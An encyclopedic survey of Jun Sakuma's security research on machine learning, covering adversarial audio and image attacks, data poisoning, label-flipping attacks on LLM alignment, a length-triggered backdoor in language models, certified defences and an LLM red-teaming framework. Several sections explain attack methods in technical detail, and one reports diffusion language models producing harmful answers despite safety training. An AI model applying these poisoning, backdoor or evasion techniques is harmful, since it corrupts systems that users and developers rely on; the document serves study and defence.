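# Jun Sakuma's research on attacks against machine learning models

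## Who Jun Sakuma is and what secure AI means in this work

Jun Sakuma (佐久間淳) is a Japanese computer scientist who studies attacks on machine learning models and ways to protect the models and their data. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples well enough. Sakuma is a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo and directs the AI Security and Privacy Team at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project of RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute. On the team's page, RIKEN says that for AI to play a prominent part in human decisions, its decision-making must not leak private or confidential information, and attackers must not be able to manipulate its behaviour.

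### From private data to attacks on models

Before studying attacks on machine learning models, Jun Sakuma worked on genetic algorithms and then on privacy. Sakuma received a doctorate in engineering from the Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech) in 2003. According to the University of Tsukuba's lecturer profile, *Jun Sakuma*, Sakuma then spent a year at IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo and five years as an assistant professor at Tokyo Tech before moving to Tsukuba in 2009. Many of the early papers concern genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by recombining the best found so far, and one of them applied the method to lens design. DBLP's bibliography, *Jun Sakuma*, shows the shift towards privacy. A 2007 paper used a genetic algorithm for privacy-preserving optimisation, and work followed in 2008 on privacy-preserving reinforcement learning and on grouping users' data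 without exposing it.

This field, called privacy-preserving data mining, aims to compute useful results from data that the owners do not want to show to each other or to whoever does the computing. Over the following decade, Sakuma and co-authors worked on it using homomorphic encryption and differential privacy. Homomorphic encryption, which they applied to genome studies, allows calculation on data that stay encrypted. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise so that a published result reveals very little about any one person.

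Sakuma extended his research from privacy to fairness in 2011, when he, Toshihiro Kamishima and Shotaro Akaho published a method of fairness-aware learning, which trains a model so that its predictions depend less on a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Sakuma's March 2023 RIKEN poster, *AI Security and Privacy Team*, lists a Test of Time Award from the machine learning conference ECML/PKDD for a paper on fairness.

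Sakuma became a full professor at Tsukuba and head of the new RIKEN team in 2016. Sakuma's research on attacks against deep neural networks began soon after, with a first work on model inversion in 2017. In 2018, Sakuma and Hiromu Yakura created a piece of music that a speech recogniser transcribes as a command. In *AI Security and Privacy*, a description of the Tsukuba laboratory from about 2019, Sakuma connects the earlier work on cryptography with the newer work on attacks. Machine learning needs large amounts of data, and cryptography is used because some of that data is personal. Attacks matter because a model that works well in the laboratory may not behave as expected in society, where some of the people around it want to misuse it.

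In April 2023 Sakuma opened a laboratory at Tokyo Tech, which became part of the Institute of Science Tokyo in a 2024 merger. In September 2025 Sakuma Lab still listed him as a professor at Tsukuba as well as in Tokyo. By then the lab's projects included a study of how attacks on AI exploit causal structure and another on using synthetic data to make federated foundation models robust.

### The main kinds of attack

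Computer security protects confidentiality (nobody learns what they should not), integrity (the system does what it is meant to do, even under attack) and availability (the system stays usable). Some attacks on machine learning corrupt a model's training, while others target the finished model in use.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model in use give a wrong output, although a person sees or hears no important change. This attack harms integrity. The alteration is usually called a perturbation, a word researchers also use for changes to training data. Data poisoning is tampering with training data, before or during training, to change what the model learns. Poisoning that aims to make the trained model perform badly in general is an availability attack. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the attacker plants in the model and that appears in use only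 under a chosen condition, called the trigger. Because it leaves general performance intact, a backdoor harms integrity rather than availability.

Attacks on confidentiality extract information from a trained model. Model inversion reconstructs the training data, or data resembling them. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data, and attribute inference determines a hidden property of a person or record. How hard these attacks are depends a good deal on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can see only its inputs and outputs. The difficulty also depends on who takes part in the training. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model while keeping their own data. In model merging, someone combines the parameters of separately trained models into one. In both cases, a single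 dishonest contributor can affect everybody's result.

### Conditions for trusting an AI's decision

Security in this sense is only a part of what Sakuma asks of an AI. A talk of February 2022, whose title means "towards AI that people trust", starts from a change in what people use AI for: from reading characters to diagnosing illness, and on to work that now belongs to doctors, drivers, lawyers and personnel departments. In its slides, Sakuma (2022), in *人間から信頼されるAIを目指して*, lists what it takes for people to trust such decisions:

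- quality at the level of an expert
- obedience to the law
- stability when the environment changes or someone attacks
- respect for human rights, meaning self-determination, privacy and fairness
- grounds that someone can explain
- a process that someone can trace

Sakuma sorts these into necessary conditions, constraints and matters for later verification. Only one of them mentions attacks, but the research on attacks also bears on most of the others, sometimes indirectly.

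People usually judge a language model's quality by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, but the score means little if the questions were in the training data. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) measured this effect by training a small open model, Mistral-7B, on general instructions mixed with leaked questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each leaked question appeared three times. The model scored 97.6% on those questions, while a counterpart trained on the same amount of material without the leak scored 28.7%. Membership inference, normally an attack, can help testers find and drop leaked questions, but Chai, Yu and Sakuma prove that an imperfect detector misses some, which continue to inflate the score. Their remedy uses another classic attack technique, adding a small, bounded perturbation to the numbers that represent each question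 inside the model. They train a generator to choose the perturbation so that the model's answers move towards those of an earlier, less contaminated version. This brings scores closer to those of a clean model with little loss on ordinary tasks, but it requires white-box access and the earlier version for comparison.

The slides illustrate explainable grounds with work by Thien Tran, Kazuto Fukuchi, Youhei Akimoto and Sakuma. Their method explains why a model reads a letter as an E by finding features whose presence or absence would change the answer. The letter has a line at the bottom (without it, the letter would be an F), a line in the middle (without it, a C), and no line on the right (with one, a B).

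Sakuma defined secure AI more broadly in an earlier RIKEN poster, *AIセキュリティ・プライバシーチーム* (March 2020), than in the slides. There he set his team the task of guaranteeing that AI works "correctly and stably" in a hostile environment, and equated those words with security, privacy and fairness. The poster's results follow the same division. The musical command is the example for security. The example for privacy is speech recognition in which the server never learns what the user said. For ten seconds of speech, the team had cut the time for the matrix multiplications, the heavy part of the secure computation, to under ten seconds.

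The fairness result differs from the others because the attacker is the model's owner. It concerns a company that publishes labelled data as evidence that its model treats groups equally. The team showed that a dishonest company could doctor this data to make an unfair model look fair, while keeping it statistically close enough to the original to escape detection. (This was a team result; DBLP lists no such paper under Sakuma's name.) The company deceives whoever relies on the evidence, without attacking the model itself. If fairness is part of being "correct and stable", protecting a model from outsiders is not enough to make it secure.

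### Integrity without a specification

In the last of the 2022 slides, Sakuma argues that the ordinary meaning of integrity does not carry over to AI. An information system has integrity in this sense if it processes information according to its specification, even in a hostile environment. Accounting software, for example, must add and subtract as designed even when someone tries to interfere. The nearest thing a trained model has to a specification is the model itself with its parameters. A model that labels a subtly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon, another of Sakuma's examples, has followed its parameters exactly, and nobody has broken into it. It therefore has integrity in the ordinary sense, even though its answer is wrong.

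A better specification would have to state how people tell pandas from gibbons, but Sakuma's next premise is that nobody can define a specification for human judgement. Human judgement itself therefore has to serve as the standard. Sakuma defines an AI as having integrity if its judgement and learning in a hostile environment are equivalent to a human's. This leaves the question, posed but not answered on the slide, of how to join the symbolic world, where people can write specifications, with the world of complex signals and sensations that only neural networks can handle.

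The argument depends mostly on its premise about human judgement, which seems a little too strong. People can write partial specifications, for example that no change below a certain size may alter the answer, and some defences come with a proof that they meet this requirement. But people choose that size because a person would not notice or care about a change that small. The specification therefore still uses human judgement as its standard, which rather supports Sakuma's conclusion.

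I would be wrong to treat "equivalent to a human's" as harmless, however.

The phrase is hard to apply to tasks where human judgement is a poor standard. According to Sakuma's laboratory description, image and speech recognition already exceeded human accuracy, which makes human judgement too low a standard for them. Some of Yakura and Sakuma's early networks analysed malware from images of its bytes, which hardly anyone can read, so human judgement provides no standard for that task.

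The definition also covers data poisoning because it includes the word "learning". A person would learn the same thing from invisibly altered pictures as from the originals, so a model that learns something else has lost its integrity. The definition gives less guidance if the poisoner swaps the labels, because a person might then learn the wrong thing too.

The definition fits the musical command very well. A person hears music but the recogniser outputs "open the door", and the ordinary definition does not cover this mismatch.

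Hiring, one of the uses on Sakuma's list, is much less clear. Two experienced recruiters can disagree about a candidate without either making a mistake, and both may share a prejudice. An attacker who changes a model's decision from one recruiter's view to the other's has surely done something wrong, but a person could still have reached that decision. Someone must decide whose judgement counts before applying the definition, and fairness may require a standard that differs from what people actually do.

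The definition does not cover leaks of training data. A diagnostic model can match a good doctor on every scan, under any attack, and still allow an outsider to reconstruct patients' records. That is a breach of confidentiality, which the slide lists separately. The definition therefore covers only part of what the 2020 poster described as correct and stable.

### Red teaming for language models

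Whose judgement counts is also a practical problem in a project Sakuma leads on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. JST K Program's *Red Teaming Framework for Misalignment of Large Language Models* defines misalignment as behaviour that deviates from human expectations and ethics, and gives the research period as fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2029. Japan's AI Safety Institute explains in its *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024) that red teaming means evaluating an AI system's protections from an attacker's point of view.

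The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funds Sakuma's project through a programme for technologies that matter to economic security. NEDO, a public agency that manages another part of the programme, traces it to the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. The project is one of six under a theme on AI security, which has a total budget of up to about 2.5 billion yen, according to JST's *人工知能（AI）が浸透するデータ駆動型の経済社会に必要なAIセキュリティ技術の確立*.

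Developers often take a language model from outside, perhaps modifying it, and have no easy way to assess its risks. The project addresses this problem. JST K Program's *Red Teaming Framework (RTF)* describes the planned tool. An evaluator chooses a model and the test conditions, the framework sends it ordinary and adversarial prompts, an evaluation step checks the responses for misalignment, and a dashboard displays the results by category. The researchers also want to find out what causes misalignment and build models that are less prone to it.

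The framework uses two collections of Japanese-language test material. People write the first by hand, with example responses and notes on where and why a response goes wrong. The second consists mainly of software modules that generate attack prompts during the test. JST K Program's *Data Foundation* lists six kinds of misalignment: misinformation, harmful information, discrimination, violation of instructions, violation of licences, and leakage of personal information from the training data. The last is a confidentiality breach, so the project's idea of misalignment includes a harm that the definition of integrity does not.

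The results published for the first year are preparatory. In his annual report for fiscal 2024, *大規模言語モデルのミスアライメントに対するレッドチーミング基盤*, Sakuma records an order for a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors and design work on the framework. The project, with Satoshi Hara of the University of Electro-Communications as the main co-investigator, also built a database of papers on attacks against language models from nine major conferences and designed a procedure for choosing which attacks to implement. For misinformation, it drew up guidelines with an annotation company and tried them out. Such guidelines make "human expectations" concrete by defining what annotators should count as a fault.

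The project does not disclose the size of its data, its evaluation procedures or the attacks it implements, so that nobody can tailor a model or an attack to evade the tests. The leaked-benchmark experiments of Chai and colleagues are another good reason to keep test questions private. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot easily check whether the framework measures misalignment well.

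## Adversarial examples: misleading a model while it is in use

To make a trained model give a particular wrong answer, an attacker solves an optimisation problem. Call the original input *x* (a picture or a sound, stored as a long list of numbers), the answer the attacker wants *t*, and the perturbation *v*. The attacker searches for the *v* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Loss(*x* + *v*, *t*) + ε‖*v*‖

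The loss measures how far the model's output for the altered input is from *t*, so lowering it moves the output towards the attacker's answer. The second term is the size of the perturbation, and the constant ε sets how much that size counts. If ε is too small, people can see or hear the tampering, but if it is too large, the perturbation shrinks until the attack stops working. A white-box attacker can compute which way to change each number in the input to lower the loss.

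Two of Sakuma's papers with Hiromu Yakura each change one term of this sum. One rewrites the loss so that the attack still works when played over the air, and the other replaces the penalty on size with a term that better reflects what people overlook.

### A command hidden in music

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already used the basic method in 2018 on DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser. DeepSpeech always transcribed the phrases they chose when they gave it the sound file directly, but never when a loudspeaker played the file into a microphone. The search fits the perturbation to one exact waveform, and playback changes that waveform because loudspeakers and microphones drop some frequencies and add noise, and the walls add echoes.

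In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) account for playback when they search for an adversarial example. They lower the average loss over many simulated playbacks rather than the loss for one waveform. Other researchers had used the same idea to make printed pictures that mislead a model when viewed through a camera.

The simulation starts with a band-pass filter, which confines the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. Speakers and microphones are designed for the range of human hearing, roughly 20 to 20,000 Hz, so any part of the perturbation outside that range would be lost in playback or recording. Yakura and Sakuma chose the much narrower band by trial because it distorted the sound less. The room echoes come from impulse responses, which are recordings of how a room echoes one short, sharp sound. Software can use them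 to calculate how any other sound would echo in the same room. Yakura and Sakuma collected 615 impulse responses so that the attack would not depend on one room. Finally, they add random noise to represent background sound and equipment hiss.

They also tested the attack with some of these parts removed. Every attempt failed without the filter or without the noise. At close range, the two together were enough to get "hello world" recognized, but the perturbation had to be about two and a half times as powerful as the music. Adding the echoes made the perturbation less noticeable by cutting its power to less than an eighth of the music's for one clip and about a fifteenth for the other.

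The main test used four seconds each of a Bach cello suite and a pop song by Owl City, and the three phrases "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google". A speaker played the clips half a metre from a microphone. In another set-up, an FM transmitter broadcast them to a portable radio in the same room. Yakura and Sakuma played each version ten times. For all six combinations of clip and phrase, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the exact phrase every time, both by speaker and by radio.

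The 100% figure describes the least perturbed version that had a perfect score. Each search required playing some 500 intermediate versions, which took more than 18 hours. The figure is a fair measure of what a patient attacker can achieve, but not an average success rate.

The signal-to-noise ratio expresses how strong the perturbation is relative to the music. It is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the music's power to the perturbation's. At 11.8 dB the music has about 15 times the power of the perturbation, and at 0.2 dB the two are about equal.

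| Clip | Phrase | Signal-to-noise ratio | Music's power ÷ perturbation's power | Listeners who noticed something odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | hello world | 9.3 dB | 8.5 | 36% |
| Bach | open the door | 5.3 dB | 3.4 | 56% |
| Bach | ok google | 0.2 dB | 1.0 | 48% |
| Owl City | hello world | 11.8 dB | 15 | 32% |
| Owl City | open the door | 13.4 dB | 22 | 44% |
| Owl City | ok google | 2.6 dB | 1.8 | 48% |

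The song needed less perturbation than the cello for every phrase, probably because a singing voice already contains some of the needed speech sounds. A smaller perturbation is enough if the attacker accepts some failures. For the cello and "ok google", a perturbation with two-fifths of the music's power worked in eight out of ten plays over a speaker and seven out of ten over the radio.

Twenty-five people listened to each clip in an online survey. Nobody could write down the hidden phrase, even after learning that the clip contained a voice. Given a list of eight phrases, most still declined to guess. Across all six clips, 46 people guessed and six were right, almost exactly what chance would produce. Listeners did notice poor sound, which one described as "like hearing over a bad Skype connection". The survey used only altered clips, so it did not measure how many people would have complained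 about the originals. Yakura and Sakuma call the examples almost unnoticeable, which seems to be a fair description of the hidden phrase but to understate the noise.

The attack is limited in that it needs white-box access, targets one recogniser that is now old, and uses phrases of two or three words. Half a metre is not a hard limit, since Chen, Shangguan, Li and Jamieson reported success at up to six metres in 2020, but distance is not the only difficulty. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) tried sentences of four to nine words on a newer recogniser, also training against simulated rooms. "Please open the door" was recognised 86% of the time in simulation, but never through a real loudspeaker at half a metre. When they matched the simulated echoes to their office, success rose to 8.4%. They suspect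 that their simulation leaves out what the speaker and microphone do to the sound. Their method also lacks the band-pass filter that Yakura and Sakuma needed, which may well be part of the explanation.

Newer attacks do not need white-box access to the target model, but they give the attacker less control. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their examples on a small public version of the speech recogniser Whisper, then try the same audio on models they treat as black boxes. The word error rate reached 53% on the large version of Whisper and about 40% on two recognisers of a different design. Unlike the 2018 attack, this one cannot plant a chosen command and only garbles the transcript. In these tests, the researchers also supplied the audio as a file.

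### Moths on a stop sign

A perturbation can also escape notice by looking like a natural part of the scene, such as an insect on a stop sign, which a driver would ignore. *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers* (Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma, 2019) therefore removes the penalty on size and requires the perturbation to look like a moth.

A network called a generator makes the moth image. It trains against a second network that learns to distinguish generated moths from photographs of real moths taken in Costa Rica, and it improves by producing moths that the second network mistakes for real ones. Yakura and colleagues add the loss from the basic formula to the generator's training objective, so the generator also learns to make moths that cause the classifier to give the attacker's chosen answer when pasted into the picture.

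The position of the moth matters because classifiers often rely on small regions of a picture. To find a good position, the method draws positions and angles at random from a bell curve, checks which of them give a low loss, and shifts the curve towards those, while the generator keeps learning. Gradients can't guide this search because moving a patch by a tiny fraction of a pixel leaves the picture, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

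Yakura and colleagues tested the method on 50 tasks with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Each task paired a photo with a wrong label, and the method succeeded if it produced 100 working examples within 50,000 rounds. It succeeded in 49 tasks with patches 128 pixels wide, and produced 91 examples in the other. With 32-pixel patches, it succeeded in five. A version that skips the search and tries to make a moth that works anywhere never succeeded at 32 pixels. The search tends to place moths near the regions that most influenced the classifier's original answer, and these moths often stop working if moved.

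The road sign attack aimed to make the model read a stop sign as a speed limit of 80. With 128-pixel patches, the search needed 753 rounds and about six minutes to produce 100 examples, against 5,340 rounds and an hour without it. The pictures are only 256 pixels wide, so the patch covers a quarter of the image, and on a sign that fills the picture, the moth would be half as wide as the sign. The 32-pixel moth, which is closer to the size of an insect, still failed after 20,000 rounds. The argument about inattentive drivers therefore fits a smaller moth than the one that worked. The moths were also tested only in image files, without the effects of printing, weather or a moving camera.

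Birdsong suits the idea better. Yakura and colleagues mixed generated chirping into recordings of someone saying "yes" or "no", and a classifier of spoken commands labelled them "stop". All 25 listeners wrote down the original word. Six mentioned birds, but nobody found the clips suspicious, which shows that people can hear a perturbation without being alarmed by it. The task was easier than the one with music, since this classifier picks from 12 labels and the attack did not have to work on clips played across a room.

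Later work by Sakuma and associated researchers returned to physical attacks. DBLP lists a 2021 paper by Sakuma and co-authors on adversarial examples in physical heart signals. Sakuma's March 2026 poster for the RIKEN team includes a 2025 attack credited to Mori and colleagues. The attack uses a mirror sheet to create a false shadow for a LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, so the detection software reports an object that is not there.

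### Photographs that only one model can read

Someone who posts a photo may want friends to see it but face recognition to fail on it. An adversarial example can do that, but it also misleads programs the owner wants to use. *Reversible Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2018) proposed hiding the perturbation inside the altered picture so that software can extract and subtract it. Two of that team then worked with Fukuchi, Akimoto and Sakuma on *Unauthorized AI cannot Recognize Me* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2023. Their method encrypts the perturbation before hiding it. Only a model the owner has chosen has the key, which lets it restore the original exactly.

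The method hides data in the pixel values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose the most common value in a picture is 120. The software lowers every value below 120 by one, which leaves no pixel at 119. Each pixel at 120 can then carry one bit, staying at 120 for a 0 and dropping to 119 for a 1. Reading the bits and undoing the shifts restores the picture exactly. This method can store roughly one bit per pixel, but a fairly strong perturbation needs four, so Liu and colleagues apply the same change to all the pixels in each two-by-two block.

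They tested the method on 100,000 ImageNet photos rather than on faces. One version changed the label of 95% of the photos on the model used to make the examples, compared with 98% for the ordinary, irreversible attack. On three other models, it changed only 26% to 35%. A cruder version changed 48% to 51% on those models, but an unknown recogniser would still label about half of the pictures correctly. The results on other models matter most because people who post photos rarely know which model will scan them, and these results fall well short of what the paper's title suggests. Recovering the original photo also requires exact pixel values, which are lost if a website recompresses uploads.

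Other researchers have worked on these weaknesses. *A black-box reversible adversarial example for authorizable recognition to shared images* (2023) removes the need for the owner to know the target model. *RAEncoder* (Xing, 2025) protects whole datasets and uses a secret noise pattern as the key instead of hidden data. (Perturbations can also make photos less useful for training, which is a form of data poisoning.) All such protection works only while recognisers are easy to fool, so a complete defence against adversarial examples would leave these photographs unprotected.

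### Whether attack and defence can end

Sakuma does not expect anyone to find it. In the slides of February 2022, Sakuma describes attack and defence as an endless game of cat and mouse, and argues that AI security, like the security of communications, has no state in which everything is safe. The evidence is a list of defences since 2015:

- adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data: inefficient, and it costs accuracy
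- defensive distillation and the detection of altered inputs: both beaten by an attack from Carlini and Wagner
- hiding the directions an attacker follows to lower the loss: beaten by specially chosen loss functions
- certified defences, which come with a proof: inefficient, and limited to small models
- randomised smoothing, which proves safety by statistics: the guarantee covers only a limited range

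Attackers defeated some of the defences on this list outright. The proofs still hold, but the complaint is that they require too much computation or cover too little.

Recent evidence supports Sakuma's position on defences without a proof. Liao and colleagues tested Whisper after several kinds of adversarial training. One older attack, which silences the transcript, caused an error rate of 99.5% on the undefended model but only about 6% on the defended ones, barely above their error rate on unaltered speech. The best of the older attacks still reached 30% to 39%. Liao and colleagues' own attack, which alters the sound features that a network extracts from speech and uses a synthesiser to turn them back into audio, reached 67% to 71%. The defences had prepared the model for noise added directly to a recording, which this attack does not use. Language models have a similar problem. Sakuma's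 team reported at the 2026 ICLR conference that diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole text in repeated passes, can start producing harmful answers partway through despite safety training. The team also reported that retraining the models to recover makes them substantially more robust.

*Certified Defense for Content Based Image Retrieval* (Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2023) presents a defense for systems that rank stored pictures by their similarity to a query, for instance to find the same person in another camera's footage. A network turns each picture into a point, and the pictures whose points are nearest to the query's rank highest. An attacker can alter either the query or the stored pictures to push a result up or down. The defense comes with a proof that, for a given query and collection, no perturbation below a fixed size can move a given picture by more than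 a fixed number of places.

Trying every perturbation is impossible, so the method gives each pixel a range of possible values and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. This produces the smallest and largest possible distance between any picture and the query. If picture A's largest distance is below picture B's smallest, B can never rank above A. Counting such pairs shows how far A can rise or fall at most. The ranges are wider than necessary, so the method fails to certify some safe pictures, but it never certifies an unsafe one. Kakizaki and colleagues also train the network to keep the ranges narrow, which somewhat lowers its ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training alone made retrieval harder to attack in practice, but the method could then certify almost nothing.

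This works for pictures about 30 pixels wide. When Kakizaki and colleagues tried bird photographs of 224 pixels, training collapsed and the network gave the same output for every picture, which made it robust but useless. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2025) reaches that size by averaging over many copies of a picture with random noise added. The certificate then has up to a 1% chance of being wrong and requires a lot of computation. With 1,000 stored pictures and 100,000 noisy copies, checking one query takes 101,000 runs of the network if the attacker can alter only the query, and about 100 million if the attacker can alter the stored pictures.

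If the computation required were no longer an obstacle, the contest between attackers and defenders would be over for changes within the certified size, apart from that small chance of error. To that extent, Sakuma's claim is too strong. But the size limit only approximates human judgement, sometimes poorly. The moth, for example, changes a small part of the picture a great deal, so a certificate for slight changes to every pixel does not cover it. Someone could write a certificate for patches as well, but an attacker would then look for another kind of change that people see and ignore.

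## Data poisoning and backdoors: corrupting what a model learns

Attackers poison training data either to make the model perform badly in general (an availability attack) or to plant a backdoor in it. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) reports that backdoor attacks typically alter less than 10% of the training data, while earlier availability attacks had to perturb all of it. Availability attacks require more changes because they have to undo what the model learns from every clean example, while a backdoor only adds a rule about unusual inputs.

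### Spoiling pictures for whoever trains on them

Like the reversible adversarial examples, availability attacks have a protective use. Someone who publishes pictures but does not want strangers to train on them can perturb them first, so that a model trained on them performs badly. But trainers usually collect pictures from several places, which weakens the protection. Yu and Sakuma tested seven earlier methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When every training picture was perturbed, the models classified 8% to 22% of test pictures correctly. When a fifth of the training pictures were left clean, accuracy rose to between 86% and 94%.

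Yu and Sakuma suggest that this happens because two goals conflict. The earlier approach looks for perturbations that make the trained model as wrong as possible about clean pictures, but when the training set contains clean pictures, training pushes the model to be right about them.

Their Parameter Matching Attack changes the goal of the search. The owner trains a deliberately poor "destination model" on clean pictures mixed with the owner's own pictures under random wrong labels. The owner then looks for small perturbations δ, added to correctly labelled pictures, that minimise

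*d*(θ(clean + perturbed), θ(destination))

Here θ denotes the trained parameters, and *d* the distance between two sets of parameters. Retraining after every adjustment of the perturbations δ would take too long, so the method trains both models side by side and adjusts δ as it goes. The owner cannot know which clean pictures the trainer will add, so the method uses other pictures of the same kind, which weakens the attack only slightly.

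The table shows the resulting models' percentage accuracy on clean test pictures, with the most damaging rival method's result in parentheses. Lower accuracy is better for the owner.

| Dataset | No perturbed data | 40% perturbed | 60% perturbed | 80% perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1 | 82.7 (91.7) | 71.0 (90.1) | 65.7 (87.5) |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 72.0 (91.9) | 64.1 (90.1) | 60.2 (86.4) |
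| CIFAR-100 | 77.4 | 61.0 (72.8) | 43.8 (71.4) | 36.4 (68.6) |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | 62.1 | 50.6 (58.2) | 42.3 (57.5) | 37.3 (56.3) |

The method clearly beats its rivals, but Yu and Sakuma's headline claim of a drop of more than 30% needs some qualification. The drop exceeds 30 percentage points on three of the four datasets when 80% of the data is perturbed. At 40%, it is 12 to 22 points, which damages a model without making it useless, and at 20% it is only 5 to 7 points.

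The perturbations are also large, since each colour value may change by up to 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. With a limit of 8, even perturbing 80% of the data lowered the model's performance by only two to four points. Yu and Sakuma call the perturbations imperceptible, but that description fits a limit of 8 better than a limit of 25.

A trainer can try to clean the data or use a training method that resists poisoning. On CIFAR-10 with 80% of the training images perturbed, adversarial training and several methods of cutting up and blending the images gave accuracies between 59% and 67%, compared with 60% without any defense. Orthogonal projection, a method designed to counter availability attacks, lowered accuracy to 47%.

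Training a separate model on each source of pictures does expose the attack. A source that consists entirely of perturbed pictures produces a very poor model, and this check identified the poisoned source every time. Yu and Sakuma present it as a countermeasure for trainers who know about their attack, but anyone who routinely tested sources one at a time would also notice the poor model. Even then, the owner gets most of what they wanted, because the trainer throws the pictures away.

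### Hiding one class from a shared model

In federated learning, the poisoner can be one of the participants. A server sends the shared model to some of them, each trains it on their own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (2023) divides attacks on this process into untargeted ones, which lower performance on all classes, and targeted ones, which plant a backdoor.

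Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022), in *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis*, study an aim that fits neither description. The attacker wants the model to stop recognising one class and does not care which class it predicts instead. A spammer, for example, does not mind whether the filter labels a message as sport or politics. They call this semi-targeted because the class to hide is fixed but the attacker can choose any wrong class to replace it. The best choice is the class that the model already treats as most similar to the hidden one, because confusing two similar classes takes a smaller change to the parameters, and a smaller change is more likely to survive the averaging.

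In one test, a single dishonest participant among 100 tried to make the shared model misread one handwritten digit. The model misread 38.7% of the test images of that digit, compared with 8.1% when the attacker flipped labels without carefully choosing the wrong class. Both figures come from the best of 50 rounds for the attacker, so they overstate the attack's typical success. The method failed badly on pictures of clothing when the attacker had examples only of the targeted class, with the model misclassifying just 3.7% of the images in that class.

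### The cheapest way to corrupt preference labels

Dishonest contributors can also corrupt a language model through the preference labels used to train it. Annotators create these labels by comparing two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. Developers then use the labels to make the model more helpful or less harmful. A dishonest annotator can flip labels but cannot change the prompts or answers. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues worked out how few flips are enough to steer a model towards a chosen behaviour in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025). Sakuma is not an author, but his March 2026 poster lists the paper among the RIKEN team's results, and co-author Youhei Akimoto is a visiting scholar there.

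Developers often use the labels to train a reward model, which scores an answer by weighing *n* numerical features of it. Suppose there are *N* comparisons, and let Φ be a table with one column for each, holding the difference between the features of the two answers. Let θ₀ be the honest labels, written as the probability that annotators prefer the first answer, and θ₁ the labels after some known attack. With fixed features, what the reward model learns depends on the labels θ only through the product Φθ. A different change to the honest labels, ζ, therefore has exactly the same effect as the known attack if

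Φζ = Φ(θ₁ − θ₀)

Many changes satisfy this equation when *N* is much larger than *n*, and the attacker can choose the smallest. Finding it is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

The theory also gives a lower bound, a price below which no attacker can produce this effect. Let *p* be the part of θ₁ − θ₀ that the reward model's features can register (its projection onto the rows of Φ). If the cost is the number of flips, it is at least

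‖*p*‖₂² / ‖*p*‖∞

In words, this is the sum of the squares of *p*'s entries divided by the largest entry, ignoring signs. Since Φ has only *n* rows, *p* is confined to *n* of the *N* possible dimensions. When *n* is far smaller than *N*, most of what a typical attack changes lies outside those dimensions and has no effect, so the bound is low and an attack that changes the labels much less may exist. In experiments with artificial data, such reductions appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. A developer could use the bound to judge how many labels to accept from people they do not trust. But it assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that an attacker can adjust probabilities smoothly, whereas real labels are either flipped or not.

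On real data, the reductions were moderate. An existing attack flipped 5% of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, about 8,000, to make a model's answers longer. Kusaka and colleagues cut the number of flips by 20% to 30%. They cut it by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and not at all on one of 3,820, because the features outnumbered the training examples. Some of the reduction on the largest dataset weakened the attack, with the smallest model's answers growing by 27% instead of 55%. Even the version with the fewest flips on that dataset needed about 5,600.

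### A trigger that nobody can see in the text

Planting a backdoor can take far less poison. It has to meet two conditions:

- given an ordinary input, the model still produces the right answer
- given an input that meets the trigger condition, the model produces the attacker's output

The model's owner normally tests it on ordinary inputs, so the backdoor stays hidden if the model answers those correctly. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces backdoors to a Trojan that Geigel hid in a neural network in 2013. Since then, most attackers have put the trigger in the input itself, as a patch on a picture or a rare word in a text, and many defences search for such triggers.

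*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses a text's length as the trigger, which leaves nothing to find in the text itself. Sakuma is one of the paper's five authors, who work at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft. The attack relies on how language models handle word order. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compare all the tokens at once through an operation called attention. Attention alone cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so designers also encode each token's position. In a longer text, some tokens are further apart, and the position codes pass this information to the model.

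One of the backdoored models sorts news items by topic but labels almost any item of 90 tokens or more as "World". No reader would change an item's topic because it was longer, so by Sakuma's human standard of integrity, this is as clear a failure as the command hidden in music.

Wen and colleagues tested four open models with roughly four to seven billion parameters. They set the trigger as a minimum length, a range of lengths or one exact length, and the attack succeeded more than 96% of the time in every case. Performance on ordinary inputs barely declined. Google's Gemma-3-4B, for instance, went from 91.7% to 91.0% on news topics, although its score on a harder test of general knowledge fell by 5.6 points.

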